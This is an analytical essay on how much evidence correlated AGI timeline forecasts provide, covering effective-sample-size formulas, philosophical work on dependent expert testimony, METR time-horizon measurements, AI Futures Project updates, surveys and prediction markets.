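At a correlation of 0.5, four forecasts count as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent forecasts. At 0.8, they count as 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2. As the number of forecasts grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasts approaches 1 divided by the correlation but never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand forecasts count as fewer than two.

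Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they handled the case of equal correlations by calculating the error left after consulting a group of correlated experts, then solving for the number of independent experts who would leave the same error. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, called the result surprising, because an additional correlated expert usually adds very little.

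*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains the ceiling by splitting the group's error into two parts. In the notation used here, the variance of the average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n. The second part comes from individual mistakes and shrinks as more people join, but the first comes from the correlation and stays the same.

The table applies the formula to four forecasters who are each typically wrong by ten years (σ = 10).

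| Correlation of errors | Effective number of forecasts | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.0 years | 14.1 years |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 years | 10.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 years | 0 |

As forecasters' errors become more correlated, their forecasts agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. Four similar dates could therefore come from four accurate forecasters or from four who share a large mistake, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

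### What correlation to assume

Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg. That would take a long series of forecasts from each man, and they have made only a few, mostly about the same event. But the formula implies that their four forecasts would count as three independent ones if the correlation were about 0.11, and as two if it were a third.

A correlation as low as 0.11 is hard to believe, since all four men assumed that intelligence would arrive fairly soon after the hardware. Suppose that they share an error of about 12 years in the date of the software, and that everything else adds about 8 years of separate error to each forecast. The correlation is the shared part of the variance:

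144 ÷ (144 + 64) = 0.69

The four forecasts then give as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. These inputs are guesses, but the figure stays below 1.6 as long as the software is the largest source of uncertainty and all four men share that uncertainty.

Assuming equal correlations is a simplification, which *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) also uses as a benchmark. Among the four, borrowing was most direct between Moravec and Vinge, and between Kurzweil and Legg. If the correlation is 0.8 within each of these pairs and 0.4 between men from different pairs, the effective number of independent forecasts is 1.5. Even if Kurzweil and Legg worked independently of Moravec and Vinge, it would be only 2.2.

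The calculation does not require errors to follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), but if they do, the plain average is the best way to combine the four years. Clemen and Winkler (1986) thought the normal distribution suited forecasting because errors have many sources and because it can represent experts who share information. It suits AGI dates less well. Legg's distribution had a long tail of late dates, and if a forecaster expects AGI in twenty years, it could arrive fifty years later than he expects but at most twenty years earlier.

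The most doubtful condition for these four men is that their errors average zero. If everyone in a group forecasts ten years too early, their average is also ten years too early, however large the group is.

### Four reports, or one report four times

Many people who cite the four forecasts want to judge whether a claim such as "human-level AI will arrive by 2030" is true, rather than average the forecast years. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

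Suppose you start by giving the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then tells you that it is true. You think he would say this 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. His report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 9, a chance of 25%.

If three more experts of the same quality reach the same view from separate evidence, each triples the odds again, raising them to 81 to 9, or a 90% chance. If the three merely repeat what the first expert told them, the chance stays at 25%, because they would have said the same thing whether or not he was right.

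Real cases usually fall somewhere between copying and independent judgment. Suppose each of the other three tosses a coin, repeats the first man's report if it lands heads, and judges for himself if it lands tails. After the first man says yes, each of them says yes 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, so each additional yes has a likelihood ratio of only 4/3.

| What you hear | Odds on the claim | Chance that it is true |
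|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| One report, passed on three times | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| One report, and three people who copy it half the time | 7.1 to 9 | 44% |
| Four independent reports | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Together the three half-copiers multiply the odds by 2.4, which is less than one more independent expert would. Yet each one's track record would look as reliable as the first man's.

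*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling of 1 ÷ ρ for experts who state probabilities. It adds that many replicated experts are no more accurate than one.

An estimate can also return to its source as part of someone else's, so that the source counts its own observations twice and becomes overconfident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of many AI agents, describes this problem in networks that pass estimates around. Something like this could have happened when Kurzweil noted that the Metaculus consensus matched his date. If his books had influenced some of those forecasters, the match partly reflected his own opinion.

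### Goldman, Lackey and the follower who checks

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether he should side with the larger number. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it uncritically.

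He made the point exact with likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. The evidence from both of them together is:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The second bracket is what Y adds. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add anything, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

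Y could meet that condition by gathering separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does. Y could also listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Goldman therefore accepted that someone who learns a claim from someone else can still add weight to it, and he thought it reasonable to presume some independence among scientists, who tend to criticise one another.

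This also applies to the people who disagreed with Kurzweil, such as the experts at the Stanford conference who, by his account, put human-level AI a century away. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts together gave no more evidence than two independent ones. Many of them may have been repeating the respectable view in their field.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in a 2013 chapter. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, she argued that nobody had managed to define the kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless, and that the dependent opinions of equally competent people usually do add support.

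Barnett explains Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he first checks her working, or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Lackey called this autonomous dependence and considered it the minimum for forming a belief rationally. If Chad copies without thinking, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey thought this was because he is being irrational and is no longer Beth's equal, so she saw no need for a special rule about dependence.

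Barnett's figures can show how much a check improves reliability. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. Out of 12 answers, on average, they agree on the 10 she gets right and the 1 mistake he misses. An answer they agree on is therefore correct 10 times in 11.

| Chad's relation to Beth | Chance that an answer they agree on is correct |
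|---|---|
| Copies without checking | 83% |
| Copies, and catches half of her mistakes | 91% |
| Works alone, and is as good as she is | 96% |

Barnett qualifies this by noting that if you know Chad never changes an answer after checking it, his checking adds no evidence, however diligent it looks.

In these cases, Goldman and Lackey both give weight to the checker and none to the parrot. They mainly disagree about people who never copied. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from the way it walks, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Each of them is rational, and they may have discovered the method separately. Still, when they all call a chicken male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. If one other person uses a different but equally good method and calls it female, the chance that it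 is male falls to 50%.

This seems a good answer to Lackey, and it means that tracing who read whom isn't enough to judge independence. On Barnett's definition, a second opinion depends completely on a first if knowing the first would have let you predict the second with certainty. Moravec and Kurzweil shared a method without copying each other's estimates of the brain. Their forecasts were less predictable than the chicken sexers' judgments, because they had to choose their inputs, and Bostrom's choices gave dates as early as 2004. So their agreement is more evidence than one opinion but less than two independent ones.

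Different dates don't prove independence either. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is fairly reliable and sometimes disagrees with her, but once you know her answer, you can learn only about the die roll from his. Similarly, a forecaster who took somebody else's date and moved it five years for no good reason would add no evidence to the original forecast.

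### What Legg's agreement adds

Legg was clearly not just repeating Kurzweil. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he accepted two of Kurzweil's claims but was "a bit sceptical" of a third. He also tested the claims to different degrees.

| Kurzweil's claim | What Legg did with it | What his opinion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power will grow exponentially for decades | Accepted it around 2001, and plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds in 2009 | A little in 2001, more by 2009 |
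| The world's data will grow exponentially | Accepted it; his 2009 post has no check of it | Little that anyone can verify |
| The growth of computing is itself speeding up | Doubted it, then found some evidence for it in his own data | A separate judgement |

His doubt about the third claim shows that he was willing to reject what Kurzweil wrote, which makes his acceptance of the other two stronger evidence. But a reader can catch one mistake and miss another. Barnett suggests asking how likely the second person was to be convinced by a good argument, and how likely by a bad one. By 2001, computing power had been growing exponentially for decades, and the record would have looked the same whether the growth was about to continue or to stop, so a sensible reader would probably have accepted the claim that it would continue in either case.

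If Legg had a 90% chance of accepting the claim if it was true and an 80% chance if it was false, his agreement would multiply the odds that it was true by only about 1.1. If his chance of accepting a false claim was 45%, his agreement would double the odds. His work in 2009 was closer to the second case, since he had another decade of growth to look at and had corrected the data himself.

Legg's doubt about the third claim hardly affected his date. Steadier growth would have delayed Kurzweil's cheap brain-speed computer by some years, but Legg's date of 2025 was four years earlier than Kurzweil's 2029. Legg's forecast didn't depend on that computer. His own contribution was a judgement about algorithms, drawn from neuroscience and machine learning, for which he relied much less on Kurzweil.

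This fits Barnett's advice to assess dependence for each opinion rather than for each person. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) makes a related distinction between deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. Legg decided for himself, but his perspective was only partly different, since he came to the subject through the book whose conclusion he then examined.

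Barnett also describes a case in which agreement is stronger evidence than it would be between independent people. If two experts have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area, they seldom agree on a wrong answer. This does not apply to the four forecasters, a roboticist, a mathematician, an inventor and an AI researcher, because their skills did not cover every part of the problem. All four had to guess when the software would be ready, and no training at the time equipped anyone to do that reliably.

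### The people missing from the list

The list of four forecasters includes only people who share a date, so it leaves out those who rejected it. Kurzweil had many readers, but most of those who found his date absurd published no date of their own, and the few who did are not among the four.

A list of forecasters who agree with Kurzweil is evidence for his date only if such a list would be less likely if the date were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people read Kurzweil and published a forecast, and that 10% of them would settle on the late 2020s whether or not that date was right. A writer who looks for people who agree with Kurzweil would find about twenty in either case, so being able to name three doesn't change the odds that the date is right.

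Legg's circle had a milder version of this problem, as he admitted to Shulman, and so did surveys. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a page about a survey of people at a 2009 AGI conference, notes that the respondents were experts but "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about the timing. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend such a conference, or to enter the field at all. Asking more of them would reduce the random error in the average but not the bias towards early dates. The effective-number formula requires errors to average zero, so it overstates the evidence from any group selected in this way.

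Which forecasts look far-sighted also depends on when people compile the list. If the 95 dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had been spread evenly over 150 years, about three would have fallen in any five-year window by chance. As each window approaches, the people who named it begin to look far-sighted, while lists of far-sighted forecasts leave out the 15 predictions in the collection whose dates had already passed. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century would have been a natural entry on a similar list compiled in 1995.

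Selection in hindsight cannot fully explain why these four agree. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were well known for their forecasts when the 2020s still seemed far off and most experts thought the forecasts far too early. Someone listing the leading advocates of rapid progress in 2000 would have named much the same people, apart from Legg, without knowing that their dates would later become fashionable. But that list would still favor early dates, because advocates of rapid progress are unlikely to name distant ones.

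### How to score a shared hit or miss

If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, how strongly the four forecasts support extending hardware trends as a way to predict when new technology will arrive depends on whether the forecasters could easily have given different answers. Their admirers will want to count four successes and will take them as strong evidence for the method.

The calculation starts with even odds that the method is good. It assumes that a good method gives a date within a few years of the truth half the time, and a poor one a tenth of the time. A single hit therefore multiplies the odds by five, and a miss multiplies them by 5/9. The middle row below assumes a correlation of 0.5 and is only a rough guide, because it raises those ratios to the power of 1.6.

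| How the forecasts count | Chance that the method is good, after a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 83% | 36% |
| 1.6 forecasts | about 93% | about 28% |
| Four independent forecasts | 99.8% | 9% |

If the forecasts come true, someone who counts them as four independent successes would be almost certain that the method is good. But if the four really made a single forecast, there would still be a one in six chance that the method is poor. If human-level AI is still absent in the late 2030s, the most likely common cause would be that software took much longer than hardware. All four would have made that same mistake, so critics who counted four separate failures and dismissed the method would be making just as serious an error.

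It is fairer to score the parts of the forecasts separately. The forecasts share two premises, that cheap computing will grow and that intelligence will soon follow the hardware, and each should count once. Each man's own ideas can then be scored separately. Kurzweil expected the software to come chiefly from scanning the brain, and he should get no credit for that even if a machine passes his test in 2029. Legg's guess that machine learning would produce models able to do the cortex's job looks much better, and would still look good if his date proved wrong.

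The four men forecast different events, so some may be right and others wrong. Minimal AGI in 2028 would fulfil Legg's forecast but not, by itself, Vinge's.

The score also depends on how confident a forecaster was. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Legg's 50% for 2028 scores 0.25 either way, so his reputation should change little whether AGI arrives on time or late. As he put it on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "Come on, I said 50% chance." Kurzweil has bet money on 2029, so either outcome should change his reputation more than Legg's.

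## Whether forecasts from other evidence reach the same years

The four older forecasts share too much to confirm one another, so confirmation has to come from other forecasts. A forecast can provide it only if its evidence could have led to a different decade, and if the forecaster neither adopted the older dates nor adjusted the inputs until a familiar year came out.

Cotra's biological anchors gave a later year, 2052, but her method descended from Moravec's. Other forecasters now start from tests of what AI systems can do, surveys of experts, or websites that pool many people's predictions.

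### Task lengths instead of brain speeds

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, at which METR expects the system to succeed half the time. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

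METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently the doubling time has been about four months. Extending either rate takes the same formula as Moravec's calculation, with task length in place of brain speed. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, it gives these years:

| Task length needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
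| One month of work (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 2029 | 2032 |

These dates use neither a brain estimate nor the price of a chip, but they support Legg and Kurzweil less strongly than they appear to, because nobody knows which row applies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for the horizon at which an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They concluded that it was unclear what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

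ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a four-month doubling time, that shifts the forecast date by only about five months, so the growth rate again matters more than the starting level.

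The statistician William Fithian found a problem with the growth rate when he reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that for AI a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed of progress in those years probably came from the tasks.

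A larger worry is that METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports both rapid improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

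Results from inside an AI company point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So the agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of a few hours, months after METR estimated that a rival's model could complete 16-hour tasks half the time. The technology writer Ramez Naam takes this as proof that METR's famous charts mislead. He adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

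He is right about the level, but the table is less clear about the rate. In October the agents did better on 4-to-8-hour tasks than on 2-to-4-hour tasks in March, so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's older trend and possibly with its newer one. The dates slip by a year or so if performance on real work lags benchmark performance by a constant factor, but they could slip by much more if the lag keeps growing, as Naam believes.

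### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such measurements to estimate when AGI will arrive. It publishes its revisions, so readers can see how new evidence changes its estimates.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, a system that a company would keep over its programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with that system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. His colleague Eli Lifland's median for the same system was about 2030.

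METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November report estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the extra speed to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

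Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They support this with six extrapolations:

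| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the help AI gives per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles | late 2027 |
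| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | sometime in 2027 |
| Growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The six methods agree within about eighteen months, but their agreement has the same weakness as that of the 1990s. Much of it depends on a single company's recent progress, as METR estimated it or as Anthropic described it, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the six dates are too early. Infobae notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR warned that the index behind its estimate measures easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast.

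Still, this evidence meets the first condition better than anything available to Moravec or Kurzweil. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The investigators could easily have found little or nothing, in which case the forecasts would presumably have stayed around 2029 or 2030. Mowshowitz was less surprised than they were but more cautious about the conclusion, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

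The second condition is harder to meet. Davidson built the successor to Cotra's model, and Cotra now works at METR. People who once extrapolated from brains now measure AI systems, though their measurements have moved them towards much earlier dates than they began with.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

Each survey respondent forecasts in their own way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey AI Impacts has run, dates from late 2023 and covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued undisrupted. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. This shift of thirteen years in one year, soon after ChatGPT appeared, suggests that respondents were reacting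 to what they saw and that their earlier answers had little basis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, the panel's definition requires an AGI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The experts' median was 2050, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2047 for the superforecasters.

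The experts gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore roughly 40%, and their overall even-odds date is later.

Metaculus pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up. In late July 2026 its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with more than 1,800 forecasters on each. The weaker milestone requires one program to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one also requires, among other things, using a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

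The platform's forecasters can see the group's current estimate and read the same METR charts as everyone else, so the opinions of 1,800 of them are far from independent. Some may also have had Kurzweil's date in mind. Surveys that collect answers privately avoid some of this influence, but the researchers who answer them have also had decades to hear his date. Most of them clearly did not adopt it.

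### How much of the spread is about words

Most forecasts from other evidence fall between 2027 and 2050, though one is for 2116. People who name different years are often forecasting different things.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | likely 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
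| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

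The AI Impacts survey is the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. Its respondents put machines that can do every task in 2047 and machines that can do every occupation in 2116, 69 years later, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. On Metaculus, the forecast for a stricter definition that includes a robot is four years later.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will judge it a year from now. Benaich does score his own predictions. He counted two of his ten for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

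Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks may well arrive before 2028. Such an AI would almost certainly satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, except perhaps for the limit on cost, yet the panel put its easier milestone around 2050. The two groups disagree mostly about whether AI that speeds up AI research will set off much faster progress. The panel also answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, and some of its members may have changed their minds since. The panel's next survey will be a better test of METR's evidence than more extrapolations from that evidence.

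### The assumption about computing that remains

None of the newer forecasts relies on Moravec's retina estimate or Kurzweil's count of connections, so a mistake in either would not affect them. However, the AI Futures Project's model does depend on growth in effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms). Its original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing an automated coder needs. The August update added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, the second of which is the project's preferred method. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that its late dates spread out partly because it expects computing and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years.

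METR's trend also depends on spending, though less obviously. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes part of the jump to reinforcement learning. Companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, but once it makes up a large share of their computing, it can no longer grow faster than the total. The post therefore forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of about three years to AGI.

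A long interruption in the supply of chips would therefore make the forecasts of Legg, Kurzweil and the AI Futures Project too early. The assumption has held up well so far, and METR expected no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that it had little confidence in that conclusion. Twelve months is also a much shorter extrapolation than the thirty years Moravec and Kurzweil needed.

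### Korotayev's 2027 and 2029

One apparent confirmation comes from outside AI. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian anthropologist and historian Andrey Korotayev analysed two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. Kurzweil adapted the first from the physicist Theodore Modis and printed it in *The Singularity Is Near*. It runs from the formation of our galaxy to the discovery of the structure of DNA. The second, by the physicist Alexander Panov, runs from the origin of life to the information revolution.

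In both lists the gaps between events shrink as they approach the present. Korotayev found that one curve fits each list almost perfectly:

turning points per year = C ÷ (t* − t)

Here t is the current year, C is a constant close to 2, and t* is the year in which the formula divides by zero and the rate becomes infinite. That year came out as 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2027 for Panov's. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is also 2029, and the median of Legg's 2009 distribution is also 2027.

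Panov compiled his list without Kurzweil, but the two lists are not fully independent. Both summarise the same history, and any such summary would include milestones such as the Cambrian explosion, farming and the industrial revolution. Both were also written around 2000. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list of important events tends to cluster towards the year it was written. A similar list from 1900 would probably have converged on the early twentieth century.

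The compiler's choice of the last few events largely decides whether the curve ends in 2010, 2029 or 2050, even though billions of years of data fix its shape. With C equal to 2, each gap between events is half the one before, so the gaps still to come are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the latest gap, and together they equal it. The date t* therefore falls roughly as long after the last event as that event came after the one before it.

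The curve also makes a prediction that looks wrong. If the last turning point was the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, others as important as the invention of farming were due in about 1991, 2010, 2019 and 2024, and they should soon arrive every few weeks.

Korotayev argued that there is no reason to expect Kurzweil's explosion of progress near t*, and that the date more likely marks an inflection, after which change on a global scale begins to slow. Modis had drawn a similar conclusion from his own list. Neither the formula nor Korotayev's reading of it concerns machine intelligence, and his forecast for the years after 2029 is the opposite of Kurzweil's.

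Korotayev pointed to a third curve of the same form. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to estimates of world population over two thousand years, which are at least a different kind of data. On their curve, the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and a little over 8 billion people were alive when the date passed.
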